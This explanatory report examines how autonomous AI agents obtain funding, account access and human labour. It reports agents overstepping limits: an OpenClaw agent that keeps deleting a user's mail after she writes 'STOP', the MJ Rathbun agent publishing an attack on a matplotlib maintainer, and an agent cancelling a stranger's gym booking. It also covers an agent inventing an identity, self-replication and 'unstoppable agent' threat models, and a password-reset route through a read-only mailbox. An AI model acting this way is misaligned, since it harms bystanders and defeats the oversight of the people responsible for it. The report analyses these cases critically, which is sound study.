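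Users' reports are no more encouraging. *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, by vmxd, describes a 14-day run of an unnamed program whose advertised purpose closely matches Automaton's. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on its model and earned nothing. Many of the goals were to write sales documents, such as "Create live proposal batch #265", for customers who didn't exist. vmxd praises the engineering and concludes that an agent with a wallet can spend money but can't earn any unless someone wants to buy. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Fortune Cat, is written in the voice of an agent on Conway Cloud and reports a balance of $7.61 after more than 230 hours. The balance alone doesn't show whether earnings or top-ups kept the agent running.

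### An agent called Sami

The best-documented attempt outside Conway is an agent called Sami. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* says that a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and no instructions. Five ran out of money, and Sami supposedly survived as a freelancer.

The agent's own posts contradict this. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife reports a budget of $30 a day and a single paid job, building a software bot for a client. An earlier post by sami-openlife put the running costs at $12 to $15 a day. At that rate, the original $600 grant would last 40 to 50 days. By day 79 the agent had spent almost four times the grant and earned $50, so somebody must have been adding money.

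Sami sought supporters because it had failed to find paying work. Two publishing sites shut its accounts, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids. The post describes that marketplace as oversaturated, with each job attracting 16 to 29 bids, mostly from other agents. The later post ends by asking readers to buy a $5 collection of essays. Nobody has independently checked these figures, and an appeal for money gives its writer a reason to understate earnings.

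In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Paras Chopra tested the same pressure in a simulation. One language model played the internet while two agents tried to earn money before they ran out of tokens, the chunks of text by which developers charge for language models. Neither earned anything. One agent refused to cheat, and the other invented a name, birth date and address when a job site asked for its real identity. Both suspected that the world was simulated, so the result is a poor guide to how they would behave in a real market.

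Qu and colleagues argue, however, that an agent could support itself even if it were profitable in only one narrow line of work, or only some of the time. They cite a developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate it would make over $800 a month, enough to pay for many agents. But the report is a LinkedIn post about one week, and Qu and colleagues don't give the agent's costs. They also cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent succeeded on 2.5% of real freelance projects. Newer models may do considerably better, but finishing more projects wouldn't necessarily make them profitable. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long.

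### Buterin's objections

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain on which Automaton creates its wallets. On February 19 he replied to Wen, "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his main complaint, that Wen was "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs". This distance grows as an agent does more before a person sees the result and responds.

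Buterin argued that such agents currently produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems, and that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, the same distance from humans would raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity. The sales proposals from the 14-day run fit his description of the present. His warning about the future depends on agents becoming both more capable and harder to stop, and Wen's project didn't show that either had happened.

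Cryptoast reports another objection, that the agents Wen called sovereign run on models from highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies could cut the agents off, which weakens the idea that Conway's agents were already out of anyone's control. It doesn't refute Buterin's longer-term worry, because an agent could move to a model that its operator had downloaded.

Nader Dabit, who works in developer relations, defended the project. In Christopher's summary, he argued that people in cryptocurrency have usually made progress by releasing something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. That is a reason to allow experiments, but it doesn't answer the complaint about oversight. In the interview that TBPN Digest summarises, Wen argued that it's safer to build such agents in the open, where people can watch them develop, than in private. Publishing the code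 lets outsiders study the design, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to notice what a particular agent did recently. Christopher wanted more experiments of this kind, in controlled settings.

### What a gift buys

The cost of an agent depends mostly on how often it runs and how much text it processes. Suppose the model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the agent runs 100 times a day, or about every 14 minutes. Each time, the program sends the model 20,000 tokens of instructions and history, and the model returns 2,000.

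That comes to 2 million tokens of input, costing $8, and 200,000 tokens of output, costing $4. The model costs $12 a day, or $360 over a 30-day month. With $20 for a server, the total is $380. If the agent earns $100 a month, a supporter has to provide the other $280, and a gift of $10,000 lasts about 36 months.

| Use of the model | Monthly cost | Shortfall after earning $100 | How long $10,000 lasts |
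|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | $110 | $10 | 83 years |
| Half as much | $200 | $100 | 8 years |
| As in the example | $380 | $280 | 3 years |
| Twice as much | $740 | $640 | 16 months |
| Ten times as much | $3,620 | $3,520 | Under 3 months |

Halving the price of tokens has the same effect as halving use. The agent would break even at about 22% of the use in the example if it still earned $100. That assumption is generous because an agent that wakes less often will probably get less work done.

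Model prices vary widely and change often, so reported bills are a useful check. Sami's early costs of $12 to $15 a day were close to the example, and its later budget was more than twice as high. If Sami spent $30 a day and earned its average of about $19 a month, it could run on $10,000 for 11 months. The agent that spent $39.26 in 14 days cost $2.80 a day. If it also needed a $20-a-month server and earned nothing, it could run on $10,000 for eight years.

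One generous person can keep a cheap enough agent running for years, even if it isn't financially self-sufficient. A gift the size of Andreessen's $50,000 to Truth Terminal would pay for the agent in the example for 11 years even if it earned nothing, assuming that prices stay the same and the money is in dollars or stablecoins rather than memecoins.

### What each funder can withdraw

People who fund an agent differ in how much they can take back. An operator pays the running costs as they come due and can stop paying, close the account with the model's provider, or erase the server. An operator who has a copy of the wallet's private key can also take whatever is left in it.

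A patron gives money and expects none back, as Andreessen did. He can't reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. If he later dislikes what the agent is doing, he can refuse to give more, but the agent may already have three years of funding. He would keep much more influence by giving $280 a month instead of $10,000 at once, because he could stop after any month. Over three years, the agent would receive about the same support.

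An investor expects a return, and how she can get money out depends on what she bought. If she bought the agent's token, she can sell it at the market price, but the buyer pays her and nothing leaves the agent's wallet. If she bought a share of a fund, the fund's rules may let her claim part of its assets.

Developers can also arrange to profit from copies of their agents. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to set up the copies' wallets. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, he can stop them spending by emptying it. If each copy has its own wallet but sends surplus money to a shared one, he can collect the surplus but can't drain the copies' working funds. If the copies keep everything in independent wallets, he can withdraw nothing. Qu and colleagues expect developers to begin with arrangements that earn the developers money.

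A funder who expects a return is also less willing to stop a profitable agent that is behaving badly. A patron has no such financial reason to ignore the behavior, but may have less power to intervene because the money was a gift.

The same person may fund an agent in several ways. Wen was a patron when he bought server credits for other people's agents. He also ran Conway Cloud, so he could presumably have switched off their servers.

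### Agents that nobody can stop

Allen and colleagues consider what would happen if nobody could stop an agent by withdrawing support. Their survey, which IC3 first released in June 2026, defines "unstoppable autonomous agents" as "autonomous agents that cannot be shut down". Such agents might have cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody could release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work could escape its restrictions and copy itself elsewhere.

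The survey cites evidence that the necessary abilities are improving. METR found that the length of tasks agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, existing models created a separate, running copy of themselves on the same machine. Such a copy would keep running if someone stopped the original program, but not if someone turned off the machine.

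Allen and colleagues acknowledge that copying onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". They rely on tests by Black and colleagues, in which models could do many of the steps, such as renting a server or writing a program that spreads itself, but couldn't complete the whole process. Those tests date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the newest models. The survey documents no case of people trying and failing to shut down an agent.

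A wallet would not make an agent unstoppable either. In their survey, Allen and colleagues distinguish an agent's ability to act on what it perceives and learns from its ability to resist tampering and shutdown, and a wallet improves neither. It lets an agent make payments without a person approving each one, but conventional payment systems can do that too. Several of them work for blockchain companies, and IC3 receives money from the industry, so their scepticism about a popular selling point carries some weight.

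An agent that copied itself would also multiply its costs. Ten copies of the agent in the example would cost $3,800 a month. If each still earned $100, they would need $2,800 a month from supporters, and a $10,000 gift would last less than four months. Copies that do the same work might also compete for the same customers. Running on many servers makes an agent harder to shut down, but it also makes the agent more dependent on its funders unless each copy covers its own costs.

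Agents face difficulties besides money. In tests by Black and colleagues, models had particular trouble with identity verification, which a human supporter could pass on an agent's behalf.

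## Permissions: how users give agents access

People who log an assistant into their email or calendar to save time are supporting an agent by giving it access. They will far outnumber the very few people who fund an agent meant to keep running without them. Each user decides, often in a few clicks, what the agent may do and how closely to watch it.

### Credentials, scopes and prompts

An agent gets into a system with a credential, which is anything the system accepts as proof that the holder is allowed in. Credentials include passwords, API keys (long strings of characters that a program sends with each request) and cookies (small files that a website stores in a browser to recognise a logged-in user). An agent with a copy of its user's cookies can use most of the sites she is logged in to without knowing her passwords.

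Many services can also issue a credential for one program only, with a scope that lists what the program may do. An email service might let an agent read messages but not send or delete them. The service checks the scope at every request, so nothing the model writes can widen it. A password has no scope, so whoever has it can do nearly everything the account's owner can.

Approval prompts are a separate check on the user's side. Before carrying out an action, the program that runs the agent pauses, shows the user what the model proposes and waits for approval. Many of these programs also let the user give standing approval so that they stop asking. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, described a system he built for himself that lets him approve an action once, for a limited time or forever.

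Permissions differ most in how much they leave to the agent's judgement, as these requests about email show.

| Permission | Example | Who decides what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| For one act | "Send this reply to the plumber" | The user, who has read the reply |
| For a class of acts | "Archive newsletters older than a month" | The user defines the class, and the agent decides which messages belong to it |
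| For whatever the agent judges useful | "Keep my inbox under control" | The agent |

The same credential could work for all of these requests. If it allows reading, sending and deleting, only the prompt and the user's wording limit the agent to one reply.

Written instructions can fail to restrict an agent, as Summer Yue found when she connected her email to OpenClaw, a popular free agent program. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, posted her account. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so big that the conversation became too long for the model to process, so the program replaced the earlier part with a summary and lost her instruction.

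The agent started deleting old mail and continued after Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Her credential must have allowed deletion from the start, and she had relied only on a chat instruction to limit what the agent did.

A limit is more reliable when software outside the model enforces it. A commenter on Hacker News described a tool that won't proceed until the agent supplies a one-time code, which it has to get from the user. But one forum user who wanted an agent to collect receipts from several websites complained that he would end up supplying six-digit codes. Every check reduces the time an agent saves, which gives users an ongoing reason to loosen the checks.

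### What one email account can open

Suppose Nadia lets an agent read her email so that it can tell her when parcels are due. The agent also has a web browser. She hasn't given it the password to her online shop, but it can get in anyway:

1. The agent opens the shop's login page and clicks "Forgot your password?"
2. The shop emails a link to Nadia's address.
3. The agent reads the message and opens the link.
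4. It sets a new password and logs in.

The shop treats control of the mailbox as proof of identity, so it can't tell the agent from Nadia. A read-only scope doesn't prevent this, because the agent never has to send an email. If 30 of her accounts allow resets this way, an agent with permission to read her mail can in effect use all 30 as well. An agent that can also delete messages could remove the notice that her password has changed.

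An agent could do all of this without being hostile. If Nadia asks it to sort out a late parcel, resetting the password may be the quickest way to reach the tracking page. Whether she has permitted that depends on which kind of permission she thought she was giving.

The agent would be unable to get into some accounts, such as a bank account that also requires a code from Nadia's phone, unless it could operate the phone. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, quotes a post in which an agent claimed it could wake its user's phone, open any app and read the screen, and said it had tested this on Google Maps and TikTok. The post is weak evidence that the agent did so, but users can certainly give software that kind of control.

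Access to a mailbox also helps an agent open new accounts, because the agent can use it for email verification. It doesn't help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun tried to join GitLab, a site for sharing code. According to *Afternoon Ops* (2026), a post on its blog, the agent couldn't finish signing up without a username, email verification and a CAPTCHA.

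Users often give agents access to much more than email. In *One Week Later with OpenClaw (prev. ClawdBot, prev. MoltBot)*, Nervegna writes that he at first gave his agent all his files, all his browser cookies, full rights over his code on GitHub, his calendar, and email that it could both read and send. With the cookies, the agent wouldn't have needed to reset passwords to get into most sites. He says that he wasn't careless and that the documentation made this feel safe. He has since confined the agent to a separate working folder.

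Users can also give the agent its own accounts. Weeks-Balconi set up an agent with its own email address, phone number and account at the payment company Stripe, along with a small set of tools. Password resets through that address would open only the agent's accounts, so the user's are much safer. But the agent can deal under a name that isn't the user's with strangers who may have no way of finding out who is behind it.

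### How often people approve and interrupt

The best data on how people use permissions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company used a tool designed to protect users' privacy to analyse millions of interactions from Claude Code, its coding agent, and from the public API that developers use to build their own agents.

New users of Claude Code (those with fewer than 50 sessions) approve all of its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The Decoder reports that experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

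That explanation is plausible, but the change in strategy also involves much less checking. For example, at the average rates, over 100 turns of ten actions each, a beginner who approves every action makes 1,000 decisions and interrupts five times. An experienced user on automatic approval makes none of those decisions and interrupts nine times. An interruption shows that the user was watching that turn, but the figures don't show whether the user was watching the other 91.

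So experienced users oversee agents differently, and they also oversee them less. This may be sensible for programming, because a programmer who keeps old versions of her files can usually undo a bad edit. It is less sensible for email, because she can't unsend a message by interrupting the agent afterwards.

*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%. The rate alone can't show that users click yes without reading, though they may well do so and people often treat such numbers as proof. If 93 of every 100 proposed actions are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 93% of them. To measure attention, a researcher would have to include some actions that users ought to reject and count how many they approve.

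The agent can also stop on its own. CFA UK's summary, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude pauses to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. These pauses are useful when the model detects its own uncertainty, but they would not have helped Yue, whose agent no longer had the instruction to wait.

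The same summary reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The growth was smooth across releases of new models, which suggests better models weren't the only cause. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less latitude than the agents could handle, though it sells the agents and so has an interest in that conclusion. It also acknowledges that Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they never liked.

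People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Most of the detailed findings concern programmers, who know better than most people what a command will do. Anthropic can't see what users do outside its products, such as reading the finished code later.

Later work hasn't filled these gaps. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but that averages fewer than two sessions per person, too few to follow how one person's habits change. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code activity records and GitHub data, and measures how long an agent works between human inputs. The study has the advantage of coming from outside Anthropic, but a user who gives no input for a long time could equally be watching closely or not watching at all.

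### OpenClaw

Claude Code normally works when its user starts a session, but OpenClaw can act when nobody is using it. Its maker, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic objected to the resemblance to Claude, then changed the name again a few days later, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. The program runs on the user's own computer or a rented one, and the user talks to it through an ordinary messaging app.

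An OpenClaw agent consists largely of text files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and others hold its memories and notes on its tools. Bau Lab's guide, *OpenClaw AI Agents*, explains that the program puts these files into the model's prompt each time the agent wakes. The agent wakes when somebody writes to it and also at regular intervals called heartbeats, when it may check email or work on a task without being asked.

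The agent can edit these files, including the one that defines its personality, so standing approval that a user gives in January may by March apply to an agent working from different instructions. The changes are usually small. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user discovered that his agent had written down a "strategic decision filter" for him that he had never dictated. He thought it fitted him well, and the agent had left most of its personality file unchanged.

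### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent with its own blog and an account, crabby-rathbun, on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. In February 2026 it sent a proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, had described a small possible speed-up and labelled it a "good first issue", which marks a task as suitable for newcomers.

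The agent's proposal replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places. According to the agent's measurements, this cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the proposal because he had reserved the task for human contributors.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains why he rejected the agent's code. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code, to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had also spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to do it, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up the code offered was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the same code from a person.

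The agent then looked through Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found that the project had accepted at least seven of his own speed improvements, including one of 25%. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and prejudice, published it on its blog and linked to it under the closed proposal. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates this to February 11. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a second post by the agent, describes the whole episode as two hours' work and lists "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

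Within about two days the agent posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. Those commenters gave the agent legitimacy by treating it as a contributor with a fair grievance. The news site Ars Technica also covered the story, using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and then withdrew the article.

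The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. His statement appears in the last of Shambaugh's posts, which the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints. He described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. He had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about its work. He said he had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported that people were unhappy, he replied, "you should act more professional".

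In his denial, he wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" in the middle of a list of things he had not done. By far the most likely explanation is that he left out a "not".

### What the records show

Shambaugh and a reader, Robert Lehmann, reconstructed the agent's activity from GitHub's public data. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this period. A person could hardly have kept up this pattern by hand, so the data are good evidence that software was running the account.

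The GitHub data are much weaker evidence about who had the idea, because they would look the same whether the operator directed each step or typed one sentence and left the agent to work for three days. No outsider has seen the messages between the operator and the agent.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The account sent the code, linked to the attack and apologised | Public pages on GitHub and the agent's blog |
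| Software ran the account for 59 hours | GitHub's activity data |
| The model wrote the attack | Its style, factual errors and the speed of writing |
| Nobody ordered or read the attack in advance | The operator's word and a comment by the agent |
| The published personality file is genuine | Nearly matching copies from the operator and the agent |
| The agent rewrote parts of that file | The operator's guess |

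The agent's comment is weaker evidence than it seems. It appears in an earlier post by Shambaugh, which the AI Incident Database also reprinted. The agent wrote that it received guidance after the attack, which fits the operator's account. But it said the guidance was to work things out with maintainers and not waste tokens on arguing, while the operator claims he only told it to be more professional. The agent also named itself as its own deployer. The two copies of the personality file are not independent either, because the operator could post to the agent's blog.

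That file tells the agent that it is "a scientific programming God", should have strong opinions, and shouldn't back down when it is right. It doesn't tell the agent to attack anyone, and its one firm rule is not to be an asshole or leak private information. OpenClaw's standard file already encourages agents to have opinions and be resourceful. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator couldn't say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. He suspected that the agent had picked up changes on Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. But the free speech line misspells "amendment", and the line about the programming god has "Your" for "You're". Shambaugh thinks both sound human, so a person may well have written at least those lines.

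Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Being the target could have biased him, but he had little to gain from favouring the explanation that most excuses the operator, and his ranking seems right. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token an hour or two after the story spread, so profit is a possible motive for staging the attack. Shambaugh thinks the token came from opportunists with no link to the agent, and strangers readily made tokens around Truth Terminal too.

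### What the operator supplied, and what he knew

The operator says he supplied the machine, the accounts and access to several companies' language models. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he switched between the companies so that none of them could see everything the agent did. Usage studies like Anthropic's would therefore cover only part of such an agent's activity.

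He also gave the agent very broad permission. When it told him that someone had commented on its work, he usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was bringing him decisions one at a time, as an approval prompt does, and his replies gave it standing approval to do whatever it judged useful. An attack was possible without his ordering it, because he had given the agent a blog and a reason to mention its dealings with maintainers, and had put no check between writing a post and publishing it.

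If the operator's statement is true, he knowingly supported a coding agent out of curiosity and didn't know about the attack in advance. Once the agent told him about the reaction to the attack, he knew what it had done with its access, but he kept it running for six more days. He can't plead ignorance for those six days, though whether the law would hold him responsible is a separate question. The Decoder quotes his apology, which begins with "if", and notes that he has not explained the delay.

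The operator may have done more than leave the agent running. Late on February 11, the agent reported that its GitHub login had stopped working and that it couldn't submit code until it logged back in. The following week it was submitting code again. Nobody has said who restored the login. If the operator did, he renewed the agent's access after the attack, but the agent may have logged in by itself with a credential stored on its machine.

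Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then became inactive on GitHub. So the operator controlled whether the agent ran, even though he had chosen to have almost no control over what it published.

### Many small grants

The agent MJ Rathbun had one operator and a few accounts. Ordinary users might matter more in total, because there are so many of them and they have good reasons to give agents access. freeCodeCamp describes a user whose agent emailed car dealers for several days and got $4,200 off the price. Few people would turn that down over a general worry about AI. If millions of people give agents access for similar benefits, they could become agents' largest source of access, without intending to help AI systems gain influence.

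Users are probably the most numerous source of access for agents, though the figures need care. *Agents Unleashed* reports that OpenClaw users had directed over a million agents to open accounts on Moltbook by the end of one week. An article that Tsai quotes gives 770,000 agents but only about 17,000 human accounts behind them, or roughly 45 agents for each person. It is a guess that users also supply the most access, because nobody has measured how much all these agents have or compared it with what companies give the agents they run on their own systems. One agent with free access to a firm's customer records may have more access than thousands of agents that can use somebody's calendar.

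A single grant may also give an agent a lot of access. Connecting a mailbox takes one click, but Nadia's click opened access to 31 accounts. Nervegna gave access to nearly everything on his computer in a week. Because granting access takes little effort and brings a quick benefit, people may not notice how much they have granted.

Users can withdraw an agent's access, as Nervegna did, and most services let them cancel its credential in a minute or two. Defenders of these agents can reply that users may do this whenever they like, but cancelling the credential doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. If Nadia withdraws access to her mail on Tuesday, the shop password that the agent set on Monday still works, and she can't change it unless she knows about it. Cancelling also doesn't restore deleted mail or make people forget a published post. It is harder to say whether users would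 withdraw access in time when the stakes are high.

The permissions users grant agents usually serve the users' own ends, but sometimes at other people's expense. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent that was trying to get its user into a gym class. The agent had found that the booking site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the top of the waiting list, who had given it no permission to act for them. Its user moved up from fourth place to third.

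The better defence is that the access isn't combined. If a million people each let an agent read one mailbox, no single agent gets a million mailboxes. The agents hold separate credentials and work for different people, sometimes against each other, as when a buyer's agent bargains with a dealer's. For all this access to add to any one agent's influence, something would have to combine it, such as widespread cooperation between agents or an add-on that many users install. In an early example of such an add-on, quoted in the Hacker News discussion of the Rathbun case, security researchers at Cisco tested one for OpenClaw and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. That access would have gone to whoever was collecting the data, most likely a person.

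## People who are hired, persuaded or deceived into helping

An agent can't get everything it needs from its user's accounts. If it needs a stranger to collect a parcel, send it money or pass an identity check, the stranger has to agree. To get that agreement, the agent can pay them, persuade them or lie to them.

Anyone who works for an agent supplies labour and so counts as a supporter, though doing paid work doesn't mean taking the agent's side. Paid work can also leave an agent no more powerful than before. If an agent pays a man $15 to hold up a sign for an hour, it is simply $15 poorer when the hour is up. But if it pays another man $15 to open an email account in his own name and hand over the password, it gets access as well as labour. The account may work for years, and the agent can use it to sign up for other services.

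It also matters who chose the work. If the agent's operator chose both jobs and the agent only passed them on, the two men were working for the operator. Paid work supports the agent itself to the extent that the agent chose the job and keeps something useful afterwards. Both are hard for outsiders to establish, even on a website built for agents to hire people.

### What the tasks on RentAHuman were

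RentAHuman opened at the beginning of February 2026. A client posts a task with a price and a number of openings, and workers apply. The site holds the payment in escrow until the client approves the work. People can post tasks through a web page, and software can post them through an API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on February 20. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had come through what they call programmatic channels, 52 by API and 47 by MCP. The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke tasks priced at around a million dollars.

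The two researchers sorted the tasks they considered abusive into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Tasks | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open Gmail accounts for the client |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library and report its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with places for 500 people |
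| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with one-time passwords |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through the client's link |

The study's summary gives a median cost of $25 across all six kinds of abuse, but most of the kinds cost less. "Abuse" is also too strong a word for some of the 12 reconnaissance tasks, seven of which were calls to a library. The researchers also flagged the delivery of a cold drink to a man in Barcelona. The account fraud is more serious and includes an offer of $150 for each verified account on a financial platform.

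Both researchers labelled every task separately, and they report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for whether a task was abusive. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It equals (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the share of tasks on which two people agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1.

The reported kappa is inconsistent with the paper's other figures. The researchers say they disagreed about 24 tasks, which means they agreed on 92%. When two people disagree that rarely on a yes-or-no question, the agreement expected by chance can't be much below 50%, so kappa can't exceed about 0.84. If 17% of the tasks were abusive, as the final count implies, chance agreement is about 72% and kappa is about 0.72, which is still decent agreement.

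Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules, which look for things like requests to create accounts, contact outside the site, or many openings at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 tasks (17.2%), of which they considered 51 abusive and one harmless. They wrote the rules after reading and labelling the same 303 tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially once clients learned to reword their posts. It is also unclear how the rules caught 51 abusive tasks when the six classes contain only 35. The study supports the modest conclusion that a site could catch a lot of crude abuse with very little effort, and that RentAHuman apparently wasn't trying to in its first weeks.

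### Who decided to hire

*Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, concluded from the 32.7% figure that agents seem to be initiating around a third of the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar's study doesn't show this, and they say explicitly that a programmatic channel doesn't imply an autonomous AI. The site records how a job was posted, but not whether a person or an agent initiated it.

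| What happened | Who decided to hire | Channel on record |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes a script that posts 20 tasks from a spreadsheet | The person | Programmatic |
| A person tells an agent to pay someone $10 to photograph a shop | The person | Programmatic |
| A person asks an agent whether a shop is open, and it hires a photographer | The agent | Programmatic |
| An agent hires the photographer through an ordinary web browser | The agent | Web |

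The number of tasks that agents decided on could therefore be well below 99, or above it if many agents were using browsers. The site also has a field for client type, but it read "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task that came through a programmatic channel.

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. One account posted 20 tasks under three names, with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Some posts listed 127.0.0.1 as the address for results, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so workers would have sent the results to their own machines. This is good evidence that software posted the tasks and that nobody checked them first, but a programmer's script could produce the same pattern without a language model.

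Agents and people may also share the decisions. In March 2026 an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired a man in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea. Its anonymous handlers told Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, that the agent had come up with the idea and chosen the man from about 70 candidates. But the agent couldn't see photographs or video, so the handlers described what the man had sent, and it scolded him based on their description. They also admitted stepping in a few times to make sure the lobster would be treated properly. They said the agent made most of the decisions, but they had an incentive to say so, since the stunt would have been less interesting otherwise.

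### Sign-ups and actual work

RentAHuman has always had far more workers than jobs for them to do. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported the site's own early counts of about 164,000 people and 81 agents, or about 2,000 people per agent. Within two weeks of its launch, the site claimed 539,000 workers. By July the figure was 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The home page, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, claims over 787,000 profiles but doesn't give the number of completed tasks.

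Profiles are free to create, and most of the people behind them have probably never had a job through the site. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, the median task had 29 applications. One task can hire hundreds of people, so the 303 tasks offered 12,049 places, but workers had filled at most about 2.5% of them. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a task and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted his application or paid him.

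Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days looking for work there. According to Wilkins, in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, no agent contacted him at $20 an hour, or after he cut his rate to $5. He applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, and heard nothing back. An agent called Adi accepted him for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, but he dropped it when he learned it was an advertisement for a start-up. A job putting up flyers also turned out to be advertising. He earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. A second reporter offered to tell an agent what cheese tastes like, and had not been hired when she wrote *I applied to work for an AI* for Hindustan Times.

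The site does earn money from the workers, who can pay $9.99 a month for a verified badge and a higher place in the listings. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. If all of it came from badges, about 2,000 workers were paying for them, though the site had few agents to hire them.

There is much better evidence that people are willing to work for agents than that agents are hiring many of them. Two reporters' bad luck in the site's first weeks doesn't prove that nobody gets paid, and some people have posted pictures of themselves holding signs for AI clients. The home page also invites human customers to book sign campaigns and product tests. If 29 people apply for a typical task, an agent with money has no shortage of willing workers.

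### Raising money by conversation

An agent without money would have to persuade people to give it some. The best evidence on how well AI systems can do this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026), by researchers mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The last of its four experiments involved real donations.

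They recruited 2,888 people online and gave each a £1 bonus. Each person then had a text conversation, typically about ten minutes long, and afterwards chose how much of the bonus to give to Save the Children, a large charity. Chance decided the conversation partner:

- 1,528 people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.
- 1,019 talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.
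- 341 talked to an AI about something neutral, as a control group.

The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1) is very unlikely to be due to chance. The claim that the AI was "more than 3x" as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

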